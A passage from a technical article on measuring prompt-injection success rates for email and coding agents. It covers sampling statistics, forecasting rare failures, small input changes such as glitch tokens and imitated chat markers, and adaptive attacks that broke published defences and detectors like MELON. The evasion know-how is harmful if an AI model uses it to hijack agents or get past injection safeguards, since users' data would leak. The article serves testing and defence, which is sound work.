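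where V_between measures how much p differs between scenarios, and V_within how much results vary between runs of the same scenario. Extra repeats reduce only the second term, while extra scenarios reduce both.

Suppose that 10% of scenarios have p = 50% and the rest are immune, so the average success rate is 5%. The table shows how the standard error of that average depends on how a tester divides 2,800 runs.

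| Scenarios | Runs of each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 200 | 4.0 points |
| 140 | 20 | 1.3 points |
| 280 | 10 | 0.9 points |
| 2,800 | 1 | 0.4 points |

The last row gives the most precise average, but building 2,800 realistic inboxes would take far more work than rerunning 14. One run per scenario also can't show whether the successes are concentrated in a few scenarios, so a tester who cares about persistent attackers needs repeated runs. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) similarly proves that, for a fixed set of tasks, the interval may have to stay wide even when one run per task happens to give exactly the right average, because single runs don't show whether further runs would give the same results.

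Existing measurements suggest adding scenarios before repeating runs. On a benchmark of programming tasks, *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) found that repetition could narrow intervals by at most 23%, and by 14% for the median model. It recommends a pilot with two or three runs per task to see where the variation comes from. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) studied the multiple-choice test MMLU, where differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance. Its planning method spent the budget on new questions until they ran out, then on rewording the prompts, which roughly halved the error.

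Injection tests should use a larger share of their runs on input variants than these benchmarks suggest, because a single token can change the result. If the model's output is deterministic, repeating an identical input adds nothing, so those runs are better used on variants. If the output is sampled, a tester with 2,000 runs available might begin with 40 scenarios, five variants of each scenario and four repeats of each variant. These 800 runs would show how much of the variation comes from scenarios, variants and repeats.

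The tester can then use the other 1,200 runs where they will reduce the uncertainty most. *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) proposes Neyman allocation, a classical method that assigns runs in proportion to the standard deviation of each question's results. For an injection with success rate p, this standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). Suppose three scenarios had 5, 1 and 0 successes in ten pilot runs each, and 240 runs remain. The estimated standard deviations are 0.5, 0.3 and 0, so the scenarios get 150, 90 and 0 further runs.

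The zero is risky because a scenario with a true success rate of 5% has a 60% chance of showing no successes in ten runs. One remedy is to add an imaginary success and an imaginary failure to each pilot result before calculating the allocation, which then becomes 104, 78 and 58 runs. The final average should still weight each scenario equally. Pooling the runs would overstate the success rate, because the more vulnerable scenarios received more runs.

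Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise unless the product uses that lower temperature. In Miller's example, the probability of a correct answer at temperature 1 is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. Greedy decoding turns each probability into 0 or 1. This removes the variation between runs but triples the variance between questions, which more repeats can't reduce.

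A tester also shouldn't keep checking the results and stop when they look good, since the usual confidence intervals assume the number of runs was fixed in advance. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) describes Bayesian rules for deciding during a test whether there is already enough data. The tester has to choose the stopping rule before the first run.

### Comparing two defences on the same scenarios

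Some scenarios are easy to attack under any defence. If a tester runs two defences on different scenarios, one may look better because it got the harder ones. Using the same scenarios for both removes this source of error. For each scenario, the tester subtracts one success rate from the other, and then calculates the average difference and its standard error across scenarios. As Miller shows, the standard error is

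SE(A − B) = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B),

where r is the correlation between the two sets of results. With equal standard errors and r = 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference.

Which scenarios were breached matters as well as how many. In Anthropic's coding test, Shade breached 13 of 40 scenarios when Opus 5 was unprotected and 4 of 40 when it had probes. The totals don't show whether the 4 were among the 13. The p-value in the last column below is based only on scenarios where the two results differed, each treated as a fair coin toss. It is the chance of a split at least this uneven if the probes made no difference, and it is unrelated to the success probability p.

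| Breached both ways | Only without probes | Only with probes | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 0 | 0.4% |
| 2 | 11 | 2 | 2.2% |
| 0 | 13 | 4 | 4.9% |

The same totals can therefore be strong evidence for the probes or barely pass the usual 5% threshold. Publishing results by scenario lets readers make this calculation. Alternating between the two defences during the test also helps, because an unannounced change to a commercial model then affects both.

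Miller also gives a formula for the number of scenarios needed to detect a difference of δ with 80% probability at the 5% threshold:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ_A² ÷ K_A + σ_B² ÷ K_B) ÷ δ²

Here ω² is the variance of the true difference between scenarios, σ² is the average variance between runs of one scenario, K is the number of repeats, and A and B are the two systems. In Miller's example, ω² is 1/9 and there is no variation between runs, so detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions. By the same calculation, a tester with 40 scenarios could reliably detect only differences of about 15 points or more, and further repeats wouldn't help. Injection success rates vary less when nearly all of them are close to zero, so a tester should estimate ω² from a pilot.

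### Correcting for many comparisons

A tester who compares 20 pairs of defences at the 5% threshold has a 64% chance of at least one false finding if there are no real differences and the comparisons are independent. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, here to 0.25%. Even the strongest result in the probes table, at 0.4%, would not meet that threshold.

Holm's method gives the same protection and misses fewer real differences. It compares the smallest p-value with 5% ÷ 20, the next with 5% ÷ 19, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. For an early search through many possible defences, the Benjamini-Hochberg method may be more useful. It limits the expected share of false findings among those reported, rather than the chance of any false finding.

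If a model blocks all 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios, the upper bound on the attack success rate for any one scenario is 1.5%. To be 95% confident that all 40 bounds hold at once, the tester has to raise each to 3.3%. *evalci* (2026) presents a free Python library for paired, clustered and multiple comparisons of language models, so evaluators don't have to write these calculations themselves.

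### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

A provider whose agents will read a billion emails can't test a billion. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from a much smaller sample. Instead of recording whether each input causes a failure, they estimate the probability that it does, which can be well below 1% for every input in the test. They then convert each probability p into a score,

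ψ = −log(−log p),

and fit a straight line through the ten highest scores, relating each score to the logarithm of how rare it is. Extending the line gives the score of the worst input in a larger set.

In an invented test of 1,000 injections, the tenth most dangerous has a p of 0.01% and the most dangerous has a p of 0.1%. For simplicity, the line passes through only these two points. On such a line, every tenfold increase in the number of inputs multiplies −log p by the same factor, here three quarters.

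| Worst input in | −log p | p |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 9.21 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 5.18 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 3.89 | 2.1% |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the probability for the most dangerous request among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

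In most of these experiments, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability of one specific harmful text from the model's token probabilities, which takes a single pass through the model. This method doesn't work for an agent that reads an email, calls several tools and then forwards a contract, so the tester has to estimate each p from repeated runs. Jones and colleagues also tried repeated sampling on a smaller scale, with 100 to 500 replies to each request, and the forecasts remained fairly accurate. But running each of 1,000 injections 500 times would take half a million agent runs.

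The method also makes two assumptions, which *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) examines. The first is that the highest scores continue along a straight line. If they curve upwards, the forecast will be too low. The second is that the test contains the kinds of input that cause the worst failures. Suppose one prompt in a hundred million makes a model comply with a harmful request. A test of a million prompts will probably contain no such prompt, while a service that handles ten billion will receive about a hundred.

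These problems occur with real inputs. Schwarzer and Niekum used toxic prompts from real conversations to forecast the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. They propose training a model to make its worst failures easier to predict. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. A customer who can only test a finished product can't use this method, because it requires changing the model.

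Single-token bypasses are a clear case where the second assumption can fail. If a rare token makes an injection work and no test input contains that token, testers may be unable to detect the danger from the scores of the other injections.

Forecasting the success rate for more attempts on the same scenarios is a separate problem. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) models how p varies between jailbreak prompts with a Beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1. From 100 samples, its method predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.7 points, compared with 12.0 for a baseline method. But a Beta distribution assumes that every scenario has some chance of success, so if any are immune, the forecast will eventually be too high.

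Neither kind of forecast covers an attacker who adapts. Jones and colleagues assumed that test and real inputs come from the same distribution, but an attacker who studies the defence changes that distribution, so the old scores no longer describe the new attacks. Jones and colleagues also checked forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude.

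## Which inputs should evaluators test, and what should they report?

Repeating a test gives a more precise success rate for the inputs it includes, but no information about other inputs. Many tests of prompt injection reuse a fixed list of attacks that once worked on some model. Such a list is useful for checking that an old weakness hasn't come back, but much less useful for finding new ones, because developers train models and tune filters on the same published texts, and an attacker can create an input that isn't on the list by rewording a sentence or adding a space.

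*The Framing Gap* (2026) measured the effect of rewording on agents that ran on GPT-4o and other older models. One model never leaked data when the injection was worded plainly, but when the testers asked for the same leak under a more persuasive pretext, a randomly chosen wording of that pretext worked 52% of the time. The chance that at least one worked rose to 82% with two wordings and 96% with three. A tester who used only the plain wording would have reported 0%, no matter how many times they ran it. The pretexts that worked also varied by model. One always worked on GPT-4o and never on the smaller GPT-4o mini, while another worked 85% of the time on GPT-4o mini and never on GPT-4o.

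### Small changes to test

A tester can cover small changes systematically by taking one injection and altering one kind of feature at a time.

| Kind of change | What the tester varies | How it could affect the result |
|---|---|---|
| Spacing | Spaces, tabs and line breaks | A word may become a different token or split into several |
| Punctuation | Marks between clauses and at the ends of sentences | An extra token may tip a close decision |
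| Delimiters | Dividers, headings, quotation marks and tags around the injection | The model may misjudge where the text came from |
| Character encoding | Characters that look alike, or one character stored in different ways | A filter and the main model may receive different tokens |
| Rare vocabulary | Unusual words and suspected glitch tokens from the model's own vocabulary | The model may behave erratically |
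| Imitation markers | Text that resembles the special tokens around chat messages | The model or the serving software may treat data as structure |

The test is valid only if the change reaches the model. Email software may merge repeated spaces or replace unusual characters, so that the run just repeats the original attack. Hofer and colleagues had a related problem when they searched for attacks token by token, because converting tokens to text and back can produce different tokens. They discarded any candidate that changed in this way. They also used only printable ASCII characters (basic English letters, digits and symbols) so that the attack would pass intact through the data formats that agents use. A tester who wants to vary the encoding can't keep to those characters, and should save the text exactly as the model received it.

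### Pairing each change with controls

Suppose a tester adds a divider to an injected instruction to forward a contract. To measure the divider's effect, the tester needs four versions of the email: one with neither the injection nor the divider, one with only the injection, one with only the divider, and one with both. The table gives invented results for 200 runs of each version.

| Email | Contract forwarded | Summary finished |
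|---|---|---|
| Harmless text | 0% | 96% |
| Harmless text with the divider | 0% | 95% |
| Injection | 4% | 90% |
| Injection with the divider | 11% | 83% |

The divider's effect on the attack is the change with the injection minus the change without it:

(11% − 4%) − (0% − 0%) = 7 percentage points.

The harmless pair shows that the divider doesn't cause forwarding by itself and hardly affects the summaries. If the divider had cut finished summaries from 96% to 60%, it could be used on its own to disrupt the assistant. The harmless text should match the injection in length and position, so that a longer email doesn't distort the comparison. A gap as large as the one between 4% and 11% would arise by chance in about one in 100 such tests, so a tester who has tried dozens of changes should rerun the most successful one before trusting its result.

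*The Framing Gap* includes a comparison of this kind. The testers took one successful injection and changed only the name of the data field it asked the agent to fill in and a one-clause justification. The original field worked in 10 of 10 runs, fields whose names suggested passwords or other credentials worked in 0 of 20, and four arbitrary identifiers worked in 10 of 40. Even with so few runs, the gap between the original field and the credential fields is far too large to be chance. But because the name and the justification changed together, the comparison can't separate their effects. Salbego (2026), in *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents*, also proposes isolating one variable, as part of an adaptive method drawn from a study of 14 models.

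Tests of defences also need controls. In *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), only the agents with a prompt-based defence had a system message, so a difference between the two groups could come from the defence's warning or from the mere presence of a system message. A third group with a neutral system message would separate these effects.

Testing one change at a time can miss changes that only work together. Suppose the logit for obeying an injection is 0.5 below the logit for refusing, and that an extra space and a new divider each shift the gap by 0.3 toward obeying. Under greedy decoding, the model still refuses after either change alone, but it obeys after both because obeying is then ahead by 0.1. The six kinds of change in the table form 15 pairs, few enough to test on at least some of the scenarios.

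### What the Gray Swan benchmark selects

A published benchmark's choice of attacks affects which weaknesses it can find. According to the Japanese technology site TechFeed, the July 2026 version of Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark had 28 scenarios in coding, tool use and graphical computer use. It used 1,130 attacks that worked broadly across models, about 40 per scenario.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition through which Gray Swan collects such attacks. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Participants could see the conversation before the injection and knew exactly which harmful action the agent had to take. In most scenarios, the agent also had to keep the action out of its final reply, so a hijacking the user would have noticed didn't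 count.

The organisers then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. Against Claude Opus 4.5, 2.5% of them succeeded, compared with 0.5% of all attempts during the competition. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rates were 45% and 8.5%. Testing with attacks that have already worked therefore produces much higher success rates than an ordinary attacker's first tries would.

Success rates also depended on which model the attacks had originally broken. The 44 attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models. Attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, never worked on Opus 4.5. A benchmark filled with attacks that broke weak models would make strong models look almost immune. Choosing attacks that transfer between models helps avoid this.

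But that choice probably excludes most single-token bypasses. A glitch token belongs to one vocabulary, so an attack that depends on it tends to fail on models with a different vocabulary. The same goes for an attack that exploits one company's chat markers or a fault in its serving software. A model could do very well on the benchmark and still have its own weaknesses, which testers have to look for on that model.

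A different set of attacks can also give a very different rate. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of long office tasks from the security company PromptArmor, put Opus 5 at 10.0%, plus or minus 4.2 points, with k = 5. On Gray Swan's July version, attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time. The scenarios differ too, so the gap doesn't show which benchmark is closer to real use.

### Attackers who adapt

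A static test uses attacks written in advance, whatever the defence does. He and colleagues point out that machine-learning researchers often use "adaptive" for an attacker who knows how the defence works, and security researchers for one who keeps revising the attack after seeing the target's responses. A strong test includes both kinds of attacker.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) used adaptive attacks to test 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The attack software proposes candidate texts, scores the model's responses and uses the most promising candidates to write the next batch. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences. Under the adaptive attacks, the rate was above 90% for most of the 12.

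Two of the defences were spotlighting, which marks off text, and prompt sandwiching, which repeats the user's request. AgentDojo's static attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, while an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, the success rate rose from 2% with static attacks to 96% with adaptive ones. Three classifiers, including Prompt Guard, let through more than 90% of adaptive attacks, and PIGuard let through 71%.

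MELON, another of the defences, runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by one to summarise the tool results. If the agent makes the same tool calls again, MELON flags the data as containing an injection. The adaptive search succeeded 76% of the time without any information about this check, by finding texts that triggered the harmful action only in the first run. When the search used full details of the design, it succeeded 95% of the time.

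Nasr and colleagues assume such a strong attacker because they wanted to know whether a defence can be broken, not how much effort it takes. Security researchers conventionally assume that the attacker knows the design and has ample computing power. The attacker may still seem unrealistically strong. In the classifier tests, for example, the software could see the classifier's confidence score after each try, which a criminal usually can't. But they argue that if a day on a cluster of ordinary GPUs is enough to defeat a defence, the need for that much computing power offers no lasting protection.

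Their results with human attackers answer the objection better. More than 500 people joined an online competition and broke every defence they faced, even with limited information and feedback. On a selected group of scenarios and defences, the participants together succeeded in every case, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. However, hundreds of people competing for prizes are still a stronger attacker than one spammer.

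Willison (2026) described a public challenge to extract a secret from an email agent running on Claude Opus 4.6, whose prompt forbade it to reveal credentials in response to anything in an email. None of about 6,000 attempts succeeded. Willison takes this as a sign that the AI labs' training has made injections much harder. But the attempts weren't sampled from a known population, and many may have used the same few ideas, so they don't give a reliable upper bound on a determined specialist's success rate.

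An adaptive test is good evidence that a working attack text exists, but much weaker evidence of how often ordinary criminals would find it. Testers can help readers judge this by reporting how many tries the attacker needed, what feedback it received and whether it had practised on the same scenarios. NIST also advises using adaptive tests for agent hijacking, since new attacks can reveal weaknesses in systems that already block known ones.

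### Counting attacks and counting tricks

An automated attacker can fill a test with thousands of successful injections that mostly use the same trick. PISmith broke 68.75% of the 560 practice tasks on Qwen3-4B, while RL-Hammer broke only 33.39%. Yet training on PISmith's 7,132 attacks produced a weaker defence than training on RL-Hammer's 4,282, possibly because PISmith's attacks were more repetitive. For all four set-ups that He and colleagues tested, the table shows how many of 40 test tasks the most effective unfamiliar attack hijacked after retraining. "Reinforcement learning" here rewards the agent for good outcomes, and "imitation" trains it to copy what it did on clean data.

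| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, imitation | 6 | 8 |

Only the first row shows a large gap, and in the others the results differ by one or two tasks. Zorz notes that the researchers chose these 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against an unprotected model, so the rates apply to known weak spots.

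He and colleagues suspected duplication, and built a way to measure it. A language model reads each successful injection and describes how it redirects the agent, leaving out details such as addresses. Software converts each description into a list of numbers, x, and looks for a small set of recurring components, D, such that

x ≈ D × γ,

where γ is a list of weights that are mostly zero. Each attack then becomes a mixture of a few basic tricks. Another model rates how well the known tricks explain a new attack, on a scale that runs from 0 to 1 after conversion.

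If a tool keeps discovering new tricks, its collection should explain unfamiliar attacks increasingly well. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20, PISmith's stalled or drifted down early in training, and PIPETTE's reached about 0.60. These results support the explanation, though PIPETTE's attacker trained on a reward built from the same kind of score, and language models supplied the descriptions and ratings. The two older tools may also differ from PIPETTE in ways other than variety.

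Both older tools had safeguards against repetition, but these measured differences in wording. RL-Hammer learned to satisfy its safeguard by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. Dziemian and colleagues used an even weaker check, which removed only exact duplicates by comparing MD5 hashes, digital fingerprints that change if a single character changes. They later found 63 nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios.

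Rewordings still belong in a test, since *The Framing Gap* found that they can determine whether an attack works, but they can't replace different tricks. Suppose 7,000 attacks come from 20 tricks, with 350 versions of each, and the correlation between versions of one trick is 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 349 × 0.5, or about 175, so the 7,000 attacks give about as much information on the average success rate as 40 independent ones. A tester is better off using many tricks and a few versions of each.

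### A protocol from start to finish

Suppose a company wants to test an email assistant before releasing it. The numbers in this example are invented.

1. The tester defines a breach before the first run: any copy of a confidential contract leaves the company, whether by email, shared link or calendar invitation. A program checks all three after each run. Fixing the rule in advance prevents anyone from adjusting it to suit the results.

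2. The tester freezes the model version and settings, and records the system prompt, tools, temperature, reasoning setting and safeguards. Every run starts from a fresh copy of the inbox. A commercial provider may still change something unannounced, so the tester sends the same small set of reference emails at the start, middle and end of the test and compares the results.

3. The tester builds 40 scenarios that use eight different tricks, five scenarios for each. Every injection comes in seven versions, the original and one for each kind of small change. Each version has a harmless counterpart, which makes 40 × 7 × 2 = 560 emails. Another ten scenarios stay hidden from the developers until the retest.

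4. The assistant processes every email five times with the safeguards on and five times with them off, at the temperature the finished product will use. This takes 5,600 runs. The harmless emails show how often the safeguards raise false alarms.

5. An adaptive attacker then gets 100 tries in each scenario with the safeguards on, and starts again from nothing several times. The tester also tries its best texts in scenarios it hasn't seen.

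6. The tester checks every reported success against the records of what left the company, then replays the same input 20 times.

7. After any update to the model, prompt, tools or filters, the tester repeats the fixed set and adds new variants, the hidden scenarios and a new adaptive search. The fixed set catches old weaknesses that have returned. The new inputs show whether the developers fixed the weakness or only blocked the listed texts.

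Testing without safeguards shows how much the product depends on them, and testing with them shows what customers will get. Neither result reliably predicts the other. A safeguard can make injections more successful, as Anthropic's classifier for cybersecurity misuse did.

The last step also needs a rule for when a worse result should delay a release. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports that Cisco recommends holding back a model for review if it gets more than 3 percentage points worse on the most successful kinds of attack. A small test can't reliably detect a change of that size. Cisco held 1,456 multi-turn conversations with 15 models, or about 97 per model if it divided them evenly. With 97 conversations, an attack success rate near 25% has a margin of error of about 9 points, so a 3-point rise could easily be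 chance. The company in the example should work out how small a change its test can detect before it picks a threshold.

### When a success fails to replay

Suppose the program in this test reports 31 breaches, and the tester finds from the records that 3 of those reports were wrong. In the other 28 cases, a contract really left the company. When the tester replays each of those 28 inputs 20 times, 17 succeed again at least once and 11 never do. The report should still count all 28 as breaches.

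A rare bypass will usually fail when replayed. An input that works 5% of the time has a 36% chance of failing 20 replays in a row, and one that works 1% of the time has an 82% chance. If the tester discards successes that don't replay, the omitted attacks will mainly be rare bypasses, which a mass attack can still exploit. A replay can also fail because of server load or an unannounced update. Dziemian and colleagues found that many successful attacks failed when rerun against the same model. Attacks on the Claude and GPT models worked again at least half the time.

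Replaying a successful injection is still useful because it shows how often that input works. The tester should leave the original success out of that estimate. If 1,000 different injections each have a 1% chance of working, about 10 will succeed on a single try, and each of those will have a measured success rate of 100%. Only fresh runs will show that each works about once in 100 tries. The original successes should still count toward the overall success rate, along with the roughly 990 failures.

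### What to report

Readers can't interpret an attack success rate without knowing how the tester measured it. VentureBeat compared four companies' safety documents in 2026 and found that Anthropic published prompt injection results for four kinds of agent use, OpenAI and Meta for one each, and Google for none. A useful report would contain the following.

| What to report | Why |
|---|---|
| The definition of a breach, the judge and its error rate | A different rule can change the result more than a different model |
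| The model version, all settings and the test dates | A small change in configuration can alter the success rate |
| The source of the attacks, and what the attacker knew and practised on | An attacker tuned to one model may do worse on another |
| The number of scenarios, tricks, variants and attempts | Thousands of attacks may come from a few tricks |
| Success rates per attempt and per scenario, with intervals, and separate results for each scenario and trick | An average can hide one very weak spot |
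| Results with and without safeguards | Customers need to know what happens if a filter misses |
| Results for unaltered attacks and harmless controls | They show what a small change did and how often the safeguards raise false alarms |
| User tasks finished, with and without an attack | An agent that does very little is hard to hijack |
| Successes that didn't replay, and runs left out | Omitting them makes the product look safer |
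| Who has received the working inputs | The vendor needs them for repairs, and others need them to check the result |

Evaluators should report model settings because they can greatly change the results. In Cisco's tests, turning on the reasoning mode of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast cut the success rate of multi-turn attacks from 88.3% to 43.5%, though the attacks covered topics such as hate speech, so many were probably closer to jailbreaks than to injected instructions. *Beyond Instruction Override* does well to list the exact identifier and temperature of every model, but it ran each configuration only once, so its results can't show how much a rerun would differ.

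The source of the attacks matters most when a report compares models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test in which Gray Swan restarted 85 recorded agent sessions on the Beam model, each from the point of the injection. Gray Swan had trained its automated attacker against Claude models, and replaying a session on a different model can cause unexpected behaviour. The report therefore advises caution in comparing Beam's results with those of other models.

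Task completion rates can reveal that a defence stops attacks by making the agent less capable. When He and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B by imitation on RL-Hammer's attacks, the strongest attack hijacked only 6 of the 40 test tasks, but the agent finished only 15.5% of ordinary tasks, down from 40.2%. A useful figure to report is the share of attacked runs in which the agent finishes the user's task without carrying out the attacker's. He and colleagues reward their agents for this outcome.

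Evaluators should also report the false alarm rate, measured on harmless emails like those the customer receives. They should state whether an alarm leads to a warning, the removal of a passage or the loss of the whole message.

Evaluators should send the working inputs to the vendor privately, along with the settings needed to replay them. Publishing the inputs would give attackers text that is known to work. Developers could also train on the inputs, which would spoil them as a future test. Dziemian and colleagues gave each participating company the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models, and gave the complete set to government institutes in the UK and the US. They published their testing software and 95 attacks that had worked on Qwen but on no closed model.

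Private disclosure makes it harder for outsiders to check a result. A tester can reduce this problem by publishing a cryptographic hash of the withheld file, so that anyone who later receives the file can confirm it is unaltered. The vendor may also train on the exact texts it receives, so the tester should keep some variants back for the retest.
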